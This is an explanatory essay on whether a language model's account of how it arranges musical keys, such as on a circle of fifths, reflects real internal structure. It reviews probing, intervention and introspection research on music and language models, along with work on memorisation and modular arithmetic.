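# Whether a language model's description of its own internal structure shows that it understands

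## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them about music and arithmetic, but also about themselves, such as how they store what they know or how they reached an answer. The models reply fluently, but people disagree about whether such a reply shows that a model understands the subject. Much of the disagreement is about what happens inside the model, which we can't determine from the reply alone.

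The main example is an invented exchange. Someone asks a language model how it organises the keys of Western music, and the model answers that it places the twelve keys on a circle, with neighbouring keys a fifth apart.

That answer has at least three possible explanations. It may be a report, meaning that the keys lie on a circle somewhere in the model and the answer comes from there. It may be recitation. Introductions to music theory print this circle, so it probably appears many times in the model's training text, and the model may simply have turned "musicians arrange the keys on a circle" into "I arrange the keys on a circle". Or the model may have made the answer up, producing something that sounds right for a question about oneself but corresponds to nothing in particular. Training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective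 Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that models can learn from it how to sound introspective whether or not they are.

A model may be reciting when it describes its own structure. Scientific American describes a case in which Claude, asked how it had solved an equation, gave a textbook explanation that did not match its inner workings. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes more broadly that current models lack self-knowledge and that their descriptions of themselves are generic. However, it measured how well models predict their own behaviour, not how well they describe internal structure such as their arrangement of musical keys.

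The wording of the answer doesn't show which explanation is right. If the model actually kept the keys in a row, in alphabetical order, a report would mention a row, while a recitation would still mention a circle. To tell them apart, someone has to look inside the model and know exactly which circle to look for.

### Keys, fifths and the circle

Pitch is how high or low a note sounds, and it rises with the frequency of the vibration. Doubling the frequency raises a note by an octave, and notes an octave apart sound so alike that they share a name, such as C. Western tuning divides the octave into twelve equal steps called semitones, each of which multiplies the frequency by $2^{1/12}$, or about 1.06. A fifth is seven semitones, as from C up to G.

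A chord is several notes played together, such as C, E and G. A key consists of a home note (the tonic) and a mode, major or minor. Together these fix the seven notes that a piece mostly uses. C major uses C, D, E, F, G, A and B. G major uses the same notes except that F♯ replaces F.

That single replacement makes the circle of fifths useful. Going up by fifths from C, ignoring octaves, gives C, G, D, A, E, B, F♯, C♯, A♭, E♭, B♭, F and then C again. Neighbouring major keys share six of their seven notes, while C and F♯, on opposite sides of the circle, share only two. If the notes are numbered 0 to 11 in semitone order, each step adds 7 and subtracts 12 whenever the total passes 11. Because 7 and 12 have no common factor other than 1, the sequence includes all twelve notes before it returns to the start.

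The circle of fifths closes only because people tune their instruments to make it close. The book chapter *Science, Music, and Cognitivism* recounts that the Pythagoreans tied the most consonant intervals to simple ratios, 2/1 for the octave and 3/2 for the fifth. Twelve fifths of exactly 3/2 multiply the frequency by about 129.7, while seven octaves multiply it by 128, so the last note is slightly too high. Equal tuning removes the gap by shrinking every fifth slightly, to a ratio of about 1.498. The circle is therefore a real structure of Western music, but it is partly convention, and one should not expect to find it in sound itself.

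A different shape describes single notes. Psychologists of music have long arranged pitches on a helix, a spiral in which, as Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, height stands for how high the note is and the angle stands for its name. With one full turn per octave, note number $n$ sits at

$$(\cos \tfrac{2\pi n}{12},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi n}{12},\ kn)$$

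where $k$ sets how steeply the spiral climbs. All the Cs line up vertically. Seen from above, this pitch helix is also a circle of twelve, but its neighbours are one semitone apart. The circle of fifths replaces the angle $2\pi n/12$ with $2\pi \cdot 7n/12$. C and G are 30 degrees apart on the circle of fifths and 150 degrees apart on the semitone circle. A model that kept its keys in semitone order would therefore have a circle, and the answer in the example would still be wrong.

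### What goes on inside a language model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, so that the token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability. If the model arranges musical keys in a circle, it learned to do so without instruction, either because the circle helps with prediction or as a by-product of something that does.

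A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but it computes new activations for every input. In Jukebox, a model that generates music by a similar method, the part that Yagi and colleagues studied has 72 layers and 4,800 numbers in each list.

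The layers communicate through what researchers call the residual stream, a running total which each layer reads and then adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys the field, and leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the total after this addition. The second comes from a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at a single token. Because every component only adds to the stream, researchers can ask what each one contributed. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one procedure.

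To find out what an activation contains, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict one chosen fact from it. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026) describes probes of a model that processes chorales as written notes. At every layer, the researchers trained separate probes on activations from the last token of each of 3,176 bars. Probes for the mode were most accurate around layers 8 and 9, reaching 82.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the key, of which 18 occur in the chorales, did poorly until about layer 10 but reached 65.5% by layer 15, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

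These results show that information about the key is present and can be read, but not that the keys form a circle, since a probe could name all 18 correctly however they were arranged. Testing for a circle requires comparing distances, as Sadek and Bakarji (2026) did in *The Circle of Fifths as Latent Geometry in Bach’s Well-Tempered Clavier*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, on Bach's cycle of pieces in all the keys, and found that distances in the compressed space correlated strongly with distances on the circle of fifths.

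Probes have another weakness. An activation contains so many numbers that a probe may well pick out a fact the model never uses. Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they change an activation and see what happens to the output. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and questions about the calendar. They ran the model on "six months after October", took the part of the activation thought to carry the starting month, and copied it into a run on "two months after April". If that part does carry the starting month, the answer should change from June to December. Swaps like this made just before a particular step in layer 18 gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time.

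Their main finding, which bears directly on the musical example, is that Llama represents the months on a circle but doesn't use the circle to add them. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and only then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places round the circle. When the researchers copied the sum from a plain "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to output February, and for months this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself.

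### Two distinctions

If the model arranges musical keys on a circle, that circle would be a learned structure, a lasting organisation in its weights and activations that is present whatever music it is processing. A momentary state is what the activations hold during one input, for example that the current passage is in D major. Research on self-knowledge in language models covers both. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites models that knew about a lasting disposition. After extra training on examples of insecure code, they could state that the code they write is insecure, though nobody had trained them to say so. The paper is mainly about injection, in which experimenters add a concept's activation pattern while the model is running and ask whether it notices anything. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) opens with a question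 about a momentary state, asking readers what is on their mind right now. A model might be good at reporting momentary states and poor at reporting learned structures, or the reverse, so success with injected concepts is only indirect evidence about whether it knows of the circle of keys.

Describing a subject also differs from describing oneself. "The keys form a circle" is a claim about music, which anyone can check in a book. "I place the keys on a circle" is a self-description, and checking it requires inspecting the model. The two are easy to confuse because a single answer can look like both. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of tones from text alone. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human listeners. The ratings jumped for tones exactly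 twelve semitones apart, and a map drawn from GPT-3's ratings formed a helix. Asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves, frequency ratios and harmonic relations. This explanation is good music theory and fits the ratings, but it describes the tones, and the researchers did not inspect activations to see whether octaves or ratios had played any part in producing the ratings.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent about themselves, sorts self-descriptions into claims about internal mechanisms, behaviour, uncertainty and weights. We can test a model's claim to be about 70% accurate at mathematics by marking its answers. Marking answers is not enough to test the description of the circle of keys, because that description concerns internal mechanisms.

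### The argument in five premises

Anyone who concludes from the model's answer that it understands keys relies on something like the following argument, where S is the circle of fifths or any other structure.

1. The model has structure S.
2. S is structure of the domain, not only of the training text.
3. The model's self-description matches S.
4. S causes the self-description.
5. A system that describes in this way the structure it uses understands the content.

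Because premise 5 contains the word "uses", premise 1 must require that the model's outputs depend on S, not just that a probe can find S. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same distinction in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, where they call an internal model of the world "causal" only if it affects some aspect of the output. The case of Llama and the months shows how subtle this distinction can be. Llama would be right to say "I keep the months on a circle" but wrong to say "I work out dates by going round the circle".

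In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this regularity is enough to produce a circle in simple models of word meaning. This could count against premise 2, since the circle comes from word counts. But the word counts presumably have that pattern because the calendar does, and the circle survived when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. The hardest question about premise 2 is probably how much a structure can depend on text and still count as structure of the domain.

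To establish premise 3, someone has to compare the model's words with what inspection finds, at the right level of detail, as the semitone circle showed. Premise 4 requires more than a match. Lindsey calls a self-description grounded if it would change were the internal state different. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded description is a model that calls itself a transformer (the standard design of language models) because its training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. A recited description of the keys would also be ungrounded, even if it were true. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes to test for this dependence on the internal state by checking whether a model's decisions and its reports about them share internal computation.

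Measuring activations cannot establish premise 5, because that premise depends on how one defines understanding. Li and colleagues would rather drop the word, because they think asking whether a network "understands" its input invites misunderstandings. Here the word appears only in premise 5, so disagreement about its meaning doesn't affect the other four. None of the five premises depends on whether there is anything it feels like to be the model.

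Critics often reject the whole argument by calling the model's answer "overfitting" or "pattern-matching", but these words cover several different objections. Overfitting, in the strict sense, means fitting the training examples in a way that fails on new ones. Critics who mean this deny premise 1, because they think the model has stored separate facts about keys and has no circle. Those who say "pattern-matching" may accept that the circle exists but deny premise 2, holding that it mirrors only which words occur together. Others mean that the model is repeating a textbook. They deny premise 4, but can accept that the model has a circle and that the description fits it. Critics who mean that the model produced whatever sounded plausible and got its own workings wrong deny premise 3 as well. And some reject premise 5 because they think nothing a language model does could amount to understanding,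 so they would say "it's only pattern-matching" however the experiments came out.

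## Learned structure: pitch and key inside models

Premise 1, that the model has structure S, has more experimental evidence than the other four premises. It is also ambiguous, because researchers attribute structures to models based on quite different findings, which can be sorted into three grades.

A structure is *readable* if a probe or another measurement of the activations can recover it. It is *used* if changing it changes the model's output in the way the structure predicts. It is *fallible* if it can misrepresent a case. Suppose a model's activations place a G major piece where D major pieces normally go, and the model then ends the piece on a D major chord. The model has misplaced the piece, and that error led to the final chord.

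Fallibility matters here because many philosophers think a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. If every G major score in a library happened to have a coffee stain, the stain would carry information about the key, but nobody would call it an error if the stain turned up on a score in D major. To show that a model's circle of keys differs from the stain, one would collect pieces whose key the model gets wrong, check that its activations place them in the wrong key, and then correct the activations to see whether the mistake goes away.

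Premise 1 requires that the model use the structure, but much of the published evidence shows only that the structure can be read from the model, which is a weaker finding than it sounds.

### What a probe can get wrong

Jukebox, the music generator from the previous section, computes 4,800 numbers for each note at each layer. A linear probe predicts a note's label from a weighted sum of the numbers at one layer, so it has 4,800 weights to adjust. If someone labeled 36 notes red or blue by tossing a coin, a probe with this many weights could almost certainly match every label, even though the labels have nothing to do with the notes.

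Testing the probe on new examples does not always catch this. If the same chords appear in the training and test pieces, the probe can learn to recognise each chord and look up its label. Researchers use control tasks to measure how much this happens. They give each chord a random label, keep it fixed across all the pieces, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. If the probe does nearly as well with random labels as with real ones, its success is poor evidence about the model. A simpler check is to shuffle the real labels among the examples and repeat the analysis to find the score expected by chance.

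Neither check helps when the input already contains the information. For *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (2024), Wei, Freeman and colleagues made thousands of short synthetic clips that each isolate one musical concept, such as an interval, a scale or a tempo. They trained probes on Jukebox and on three sizes of MusicGen, a music generator from Meta. The Jukebox probes averaged 0.984 out of 1 across seven concepts. But probes trained on standard measurements computed directly from the sound, without a music model, averaged 0.936, higher than the probes on two of the three MusicGens. For naming notes, probes trained on chroma, which adds up the energy at each of the twelve note names, scored 0.954, compared with 0.951 for Jukebox. A good probe score for notes is therefore mostly evidence that the sound itself contains that information.

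MusicGen first converts sound into tokens, and its later layers make musical concepts easier for probes to read than they were in those tokens. Probes of the tokens averaged 0.701, while probes of the later layers averaged between 0.914 and 0.950.

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) raises a further problem with more elaborate readers, in the context of video models. When a language model attached to a video model fluently describes what the video model has learned, the descriptions may come from the language model's own training.

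### A readable quantity that the answer did not depend on

The clearest warning comes from arithmetic. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers from scratch on one task. The network receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, and has to give the digit at that position when someone writes $N$ in base $B$. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 in position 0 and 15 again in position 1, because $255 = 15 \times 16 + 15$. The answer is always

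$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

which suggests an obvious procedure: raise the base to the power $D$, divide $N$ by the result, drop the fraction, and take the remainder on division by $B$. The three networks answered 99.83% of questions correctly on combinations of numbers and bases that were absent from their training.

Probes seemed to show that the networks followed this procedure. At the token that gives $D$, a linear probe recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with 0.96. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a probe predicts, so 1 is perfect.) Predicting the same quantities from the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ gave only 0.25 and 0.50. But Darade and Thorat could also read several of the quantities from untrained, randomly weighted networks of the same design, in some cases nearly as well, which gives some reason to doubt the probe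 evidence.

They then tested how the network uses the $D$ token. The positions that produce the answer read from this token through attention, and blocking that route in every layer cut accuracy to about 32%. To find out what the route carries, they replaced what the answer positions read from the token with what those positions would have read in a different question.

When $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. When $N = 100$ and the others stay the same, the quotient is 6.25 and the answer is 6. If the route carries the quotient, swapping in what it carries for the second question should change the first question's answer from 15 to 6. In the experiments, swaps between questions that differed only in $N$ or only in $B$ never changed an answer. When only $D$ differed, the network gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. So the route passes on which digit the question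 asks for. The quotient is readable at the same token at 0.96, but the answer positions do not take it from there.

Darade and Thorat's search for a small set of sufficient connections suggests that $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel to the answer positions mostly separately and meet there. They caution that they did not analyze what happens after that, so the network may still do some sort of division at the end. Even so, anyone relying on the probes alone would have misunderstood how the information flows. Similarly, the language model Llama represents the months as a circle but does not use that circle to add months. A circle of fifths in some layer of a model could likewise be real and easy to read but irrelevant to how the model answers questions about keys.

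### The pitch helix in two music generators

The July 2026 study by Yagi and colleagues concerns the shape of a model's arrangement of notes, which probe accuracy leaves open. They played Jukebox and MusicGen single notes, covering the 36 semitones of three octaves on each of 92 synthesised instruments. At every layer they averaged the activations over the length of the note, which gives one point per note. They then found the five directions in which the 36 points vary most, tried all ten ways of choosing three of these, and fitted a helix to the points in each resulting three-dimensional space. Their score, called helicality, is high when the points lie close to the fitted helix:

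$$\text{Helicality} = \left( \frac{1}{36} \sum_{p=1}^{36} \left| x_p - y(p) \right|^2 \right)^{-1}$$

where $x_p$ is the point for note $p$ and $y(p)$ is the matching point on the helix. Each instrument's score is the best that any layer and any choice of directions achieved.

Random points scored 0.371, and every instrument scored higher in both models. The average across instruments was 2.28 in Jukebox and 1.16 in MusicGen. The researchers conclude that both models embed pitch as a helix. In Jukebox, the scores ranged from 0.812 for the ocarina to 9.410 for the Hammond organ.

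The Hammond organ result is impressive, but the random figure of 0.371 is easy to beat. Even pure tones, which the researchers count as forming no helix, scored 0.619. The researchers also had 720 chances per instrument to find a helix in Jukebox (72 layers times ten choices of directions), while the random figure seems to be an average over single sets of points. A fairer comparison might be with a smooth curve with no octave structure, since any arrangement that runs in order from low notes to high will probably fit a helix better than scattered points do. Some of the fitted helices are also wrong. The one for a clean electric guitar turned twice per octave, which puts C and F♯ at the same angle even though they are different notes.

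The effect of the instrument followed a simple pattern in the harmonics, which are the multiples of the fundamental frequency that a note on most instruments also contains. Yagi and colleagues synthesised tones with 137 combinations of harmonics and found that those at two, four and eight times the fundamental made the helix clearer, while those at three, five, six and seven times generally blurred it. The best tone, at 7.744, contained only the fundamental and frequencies at a half, two, four and eight times it. When that tone is raised by an octave, four of its five frequencies match frequencies in the original. Notes an octave apart are therefore alike in the signal before Jukebox processes them.

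This doesn't necessarily count against the models, since the octave may be special to human listeners partly because of the same overlap. But it leaves open how much of the helix Jukebox learned, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether it originates in the transformer or in an earlier stage. The helix is readable, at least for some instruments, but because they made no interventions, nobody knows whether either model uses it to compose.

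### The circle of fifths in learned chords

The circle of fifths can emerge in networks that learn from music. *From Context to Concept* (2018) describes an early case with word2vec. This method trains a small network to predict which words appear near a given word, and in doing so gives each word a list of numbers called an embedding. The study used short slices of music in place of words, and the average distances between pieces in different keys followed the circle. However, the training data included every piece in all twelve keys.

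Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026), in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, tested how much this matters. They applied the same family of methods to chord labels from the first movements of Beethoven's piano sonatas and from the Beatles' songs, reducing the labels to the 12 major and 12 minor chords. They trained some embeddings on the music as written and others on versions transposed into all 12 keys.

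Two of their measures test how closely the chord embeddings match the circle of fifths. Cyclic ordering error compares the order of the chords around a two-dimensional map of the embeddings with their order on the circle, and 0 means a perfect match. Template correlation compares the distances between all pairs of chords with the distances on an ideal circle, and 1 means the two sets of distances have the same ranking. The table gives the results for major chords, then minor chords.

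| Training data | Cyclic ordering error | Template correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, transposed | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.868 / 0.958 |
| Beethoven, as written | 0.007 / 0.007 | 0.736 / 0.793 |
| Beatles, transposed | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.914 / 0.780 |
| Beatles, as written | 0.000 / 0.111 | 0.769 / 0.594 |

Transposing all the music makes the twelve keys statistically identical, so, as the researchers point out, part of this regularity comes from the transposition and not from Beethoven's music. I put less weight on the perfect zeros than on the rows for music as written.

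The circle of fifths still appears there, though it is a little less regular in the Beatles' minor chords. Transposition pushes the chords towards some ring-like arrangement, but a ring in semitone order would treat the keys just as equally, so the spacing by fifths comes from the music.

Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also measured how often a chord in a given key lies closer to that key's centre than a chord outside the key. This was true about 90% of the time for embeddings trained on transposed Beethoven. The figure was near 50% for random embeddings, for trained embeddings with permuted labels, and for embeddings trained after the researchers had shuffled chords across the whole collection. But when they shuffled only the order of the chords within each sequence, it was still about 92%. The embeddings mostly record which chords appear in the same passages, and hardly depend on the order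 of those chords. This leaves out much of what matters to a musician, because moving from G to C can close a piece in C major but moving from C to G can't.

A similar circle appears in ChordBERT, a small transformer that learns to fill in missing chords. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) averaged its activations for each of the 24 chords over 371 Bach chorales and found the major and minor chords on two interleaved circles of fifths. The cosine similarity between these positions and a prediction based on the chords' symmetry was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. However, they chose the layer because the structure was strong there, and they took the prediction's free parameters from ChordBERT's own activations, so the close match is less surprising than it would otherwise be.

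Models of recorded music may arrange keys slightly differently. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) reports a ring of key-related patterns in two such models, MuQ and MusicFM. The ring centres on the subdominant, the note a fifth below the tonic (F in the key of C major). For pieces in minor keys, it tends to follow the major key with the same notes.

### Changing the music by changing the model

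None of the results on pitch and chords so far shows that a model uses its structure. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues shifted chord embeddings from one key towards another, and for transposed Beethoven the nearest chord then belonged to the new key 63% of the time. But their model only learns embeddings and doesn't compose, so they couldn't test whether the shift would change the music a model writes.

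In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), Singh, Cherep and Maes trained sparse autoencoders on MusicGen, a model that generates music. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. After filtering, 4,697 patterns remained across all their settings. Some correspond to familiar categories, such as taiko drums or Baroque harpsichord, and others to things musicians rarely name, such as a single instrument holding a single note.

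They then added one pattern at a time while MusicGen composed from the prompt "Simple melody". Depending on the setting, 15% to 35% of the patterns made the music more similar, by an automatic measure, to the recordings that had activated them most. Ten listeners also tried to pick which of three clips matched a target. They chose the clip with the added pattern 66 times out of 100, the unchanged clip 17 times, and a clip with a random change of the same size 17 times. The listening test used the 50 patterns that worked best, so it shows that MusicGen uses some of these patterns but not that it uses most of them. The named examples are mainly instruments and genres, so they provide little evidence about keys.

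The best evidence that a model uses its information about keys comes from Aria, the model of written notes whose mode and key probes the previous section described. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* studies cadences, the points where a phrase comes to rest. In C major, the usual cadence goes from a G major chord (G, B, D) to the home chord, C major. The researchers cut Bach chorales off after the first of these chords and lowered one of its notes by a semitone, which in C major turns G major into G minor. In major chorales, Aria went on to the home chord in 87.5% of continuations after the original chord and 51.4% after the altered one.

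Next they gave Aria the original chorale, but replaced the activation of its last token at one layer with the activation from the altered version. In layers 0 to 5 this made little difference. From about layer 6, Aria increasingly continued the music as though the chord had been minor, although the notes it was given were major.

This is the closest any of the music studies comes to showing fallibility, because Aria's activations represent the wrong chord and its output follows them. It falls short in two ways. First, the researchers caused the error, whereas a full test would trace one of Aria's own mistakes to the same place in the model. Second, they swapped the token's entire activation, which in late layers probably already contains Aria's choice of the next note, so the swap may just copy that choice.

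A more selective intervention avoids the second problem. A trained probe has a list of weights for each key, and subtracting one list from another gives a direction in the model's activations that leads from one key to the other. The researchers added such directions while Aria was composing. Without the change, 81% of cadences in major chorales went to the home chord. When they pushed towards the relative minor, which has the same notes (A minor for C major), 32% went to the minor key's home chord. When they pushed towards the parallel minor (C minor for C major), 57% did. They tried several strengths and reported the one with the largest effect, but chance is unlikely to explain why the music moved to the right chord in both cases.

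Pushing along the direction for mode, from major to minor in general, worked less well. Cadences on the home chord fell by nearly half, from 110 to 58, but the others were spread over many different chords. Probes can detect the mode in Aria quite well, but pushing along the mode direction gives much less control over the harmony than pushing along the key direction.

The probe results also hint at how Aria arranges the keys. Probes reached 83.4% when the researchers grouped keys with the same notes, such as C major and A minor, but only 65.3% when they grouped keys with the same tonic, such as C major and C minor. This fits the circle of fifths, where C major and A minor share a position. But moving music between chosen pairs of keys doesn't settle whether Aria uses this circular arrangement. For that, turning the activations by one twelfth of the circle would have to move the music by a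 fifth, and two twelfths by two fifths, whatever the starting key.

### Models that can talk

Jukebox, MusicGen, Aria and ChordBERT produce sound, notes or chords, so nobody can ask them how they organise the keys. Language models can answer that question, but there is much less evidence about their musical structure.

Most of the evidence that language models have learned the structure of pitch comes from what they write. Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of each pair of 25 tones across two octaves, ten times per pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prompt also contained three real human ratings as examples. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human listeners, which is about as high as possible, since the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.90. The researchers had collected the human pitch ratings themselves, so they argue that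 the models had not seen them in training.

The helix they drew from GPT-3's ratings is less independent evidence than it looks, because they first averaged the ratings of all pairs of tones the same distance apart. After that step, the similarity of two tones depends only on the interval between them, and a jump in similarity at twelve semitones is enough to bend the map into a spiral with one turn per octave. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the result as a case in which helices best capture the judgements of both humans and language models. It also cites an old objection from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances have to obey, in which case a map of them can mislead even for people.

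The more basic problem is that a model could produce such ratings without a helix. It could convert each tone to its note name and give a higher rating whenever two names match. On the three grades, GPT-4's pitch helix does not yet count even as readable, because the researchers measured no activations.

*Large Language Models' Internal Perception of Symbolic Music* (Shin and Kaneko, 2025) also examines only outputs, despite its title. Shin and Kaneko had GPT-4 write 16,250 short pieces as lists of notes, covering every combination of 13 genres and 25 styles. They then trained a small network on only these pieces, and it classified the genres of real music with a score of 0.453 out of 1. Chance is 0.077, and MusicBERT, a specialised model trained on real music, reaches 0.784. GPT-4's pieces evidently contain some of what distinguishes the genres. GPT-4 did far worse when Shin and Kaneko showed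 it the real pieces and asked for the genre directly, scoring 0.150, although they counted only exact matches with the official label, which may have been too strict.

In one example, GPT-4 worked through the chords of a piece and correctly described their pattern as common in pop, classical and folk music, which did little to help choose between those genres. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably do better on all of this, but their scores would still measure only outputs.

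### The night sky in language models

Of the other structures researchers have looked for inside language models, a map of the sky is the most similar to the circle of keys, apart from the months. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and gave these to seven open models. They took the eight directions in which the activations varied most and fitted a linear map from these to the true positions on the celestial sphere. They predicted each object's position using a map fitted on the other 187.

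This worked in six of the seven models. At the best layers, the predictions accounted for 65 to 85% of the variation in position, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees. The researchers also checked whether the models might hold a flat chart instead of a sphere. A flat chart has an edge where one side of the map stops and the other begins, and the researchers found no trace of such an edge in these directions.

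Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same activations and found that the sphere is only the coarsest part of the pattern. In five of the seven models, they also found finer components called spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere roughly what sine waves are to a circle. In Mistral Large 2, the model studied most thoroughly, the coarse component had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true sky, and the next finer component had a similarity of 0.73.

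It is unclear what the models do with this map. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI and the exception among the seven, the sphere was barely readable, yet the model placed over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly for coordinates. Other models also gave coordinates far more precise than those researchers could read from their activations. These answers probably did not come from the map at the precision found there. The map also depends on the question. When the sentences concerned a star's age or discovery rather than its neighbours, the sphere disappeared from the eight main directions.

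This complicates the use of self-descriptions as evidence, because all seven models could presumably output the sentence "I place the stars on a sphere" when astronomy books describe the sky that way. By the best available measurement, the sentence would be true of six models but doubtful for gpt-oss-120b, even though its answers about the stars' positions are accurate. A model can therefore give accurate answers about a subject without having the expected internal structure, at least as far as current methods can detect.

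### The missing study

Musical structure is thus best documented in models that do not produce language, and researchers have mostly examined the internals of language models for other things. No published study appears to have mapped keys or pitches inside a language model and also asked the model to describe how it arranges them. Marjieh and colleagues asked for explanations but did not examine internal structure, while Berdnikov and Liokumovich examined it but asked only for coordinates.

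The missing study looks feasible. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2 have public weights, and there are only 24 major and minor keys to test. The sky results suggest using sentences about neighbouring keys, since a circle might not show up in sentences about which composers liked E♭ major. The researchers would have to compare the circle of fifths with the semitone circle and with alphabetical order, repeat the analysis with shuffled key names, and then rotate the circle to see whether the model's answers about keys shift with it. It would be worth asking the model to describe what it does only after these tests.

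Even if researchers clearly found a circle of fifths inside a model trained mainly on text, its origin would be uncertain. The points on the circle would be the names of keys, and the model could have learned their arrangement from what people write about pieces of music or from the many pages that print the circle of fifths. This uncertainty is less of a problem in the studies of Aria and Jukebox.

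## Overfitting, memorisation and surface regularities

Even if researchers found the twelve keys arranged in a circle inside a language model, Premise 2 would still require the circle to be a feature of music itself, and not only of what people write about music. Critics who doubt this may mean any of four things, each of which predicts different evidence.

A model overfits when it does worse on new examples than on its training examples. Memorising means storing each example with its answer and producing answers by retrieving them. The two often occur together, but a network can memorise without overfitting. For example, there are only 144 ways to add one of twelve intervals to one of twelve notes, so a network could store all 144 answers, and there would be no new cases for it to get wrong.

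A shortcut is a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't what the question is about. If most of the E major pieces in a collection are for guitar, a model can identify the key fairly well by detecting guitars. It will succeed on new recordings from the same collection but fail on a string quartet in E major.

Finally, a model may learn true statistics of text about a domain. Writers probably mention C major and G major together more often than C major and F♯ major, presumably because of a fact about music. A model that has learned this pattern in the writing will handle new sentences, and will go wrong mainly where the writing doesn't match the music.

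| What the model has done | Result on new examples from the same source | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | Worse than on training examples | Compare the two scores |
| Memorised examples | Near chance, unless it also learned a rule | Withhold some cases completely |
| Relied on a shortcut | Good | Remove or reverse the cue |
| Learned text statistics | Good | Find cases where the text and the domain disagree |

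### From stored answers to a rule

The best-understood case of memorising is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a twelve-hour clock, so 7 + 7 is 2. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible pairs of numbers and withhold the rest. In a typical run, the network soon gets every training pair right but does badly on the withheld pairs, so at that stage it has memorised the training pairs. If training continues for much longer, usually with a penalty on large weights, accuracy on the withheld pairs rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

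By then the network has turned the numbers into angles. For addition that wraps around at $p$, it settles on a few frequencies $k$, each of which gives an angle per step of $w = 2\pi k/p$. It represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, does the same for $b$, and combines them using the school identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

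$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_w \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the maximum from every frequency.

With C as 0, G is note 7 and a fifth is 7 semitones, so the fifth above G should be note 2, which is D. If the network used only the semitone circle ($k = 1$, or 30 degrees per step), D would score 1 and its neighbours C♯ and E♭ would score 0.87, nearly as much. Adding the circle of fifths ($k = 7$, or 210 degrees per step) gives D another 1 and takes 0.87 from C♯ and E♭, which drop to 0. The best wrong answers are then C and E, which score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 against D's 2, so here the two circles together separate D from the wrong answers better than the semitone circle does alone.

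*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces how two-layer networks come to use particular frequencies. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on how large each one was at the start and how well its phases were aligned. So a network trained to add intervals could end up with a circle of fifths by chance. The circle would reflect the arithmetic of twelve notes, but it would be no evidence that the network had learned anything about fifths in particular.

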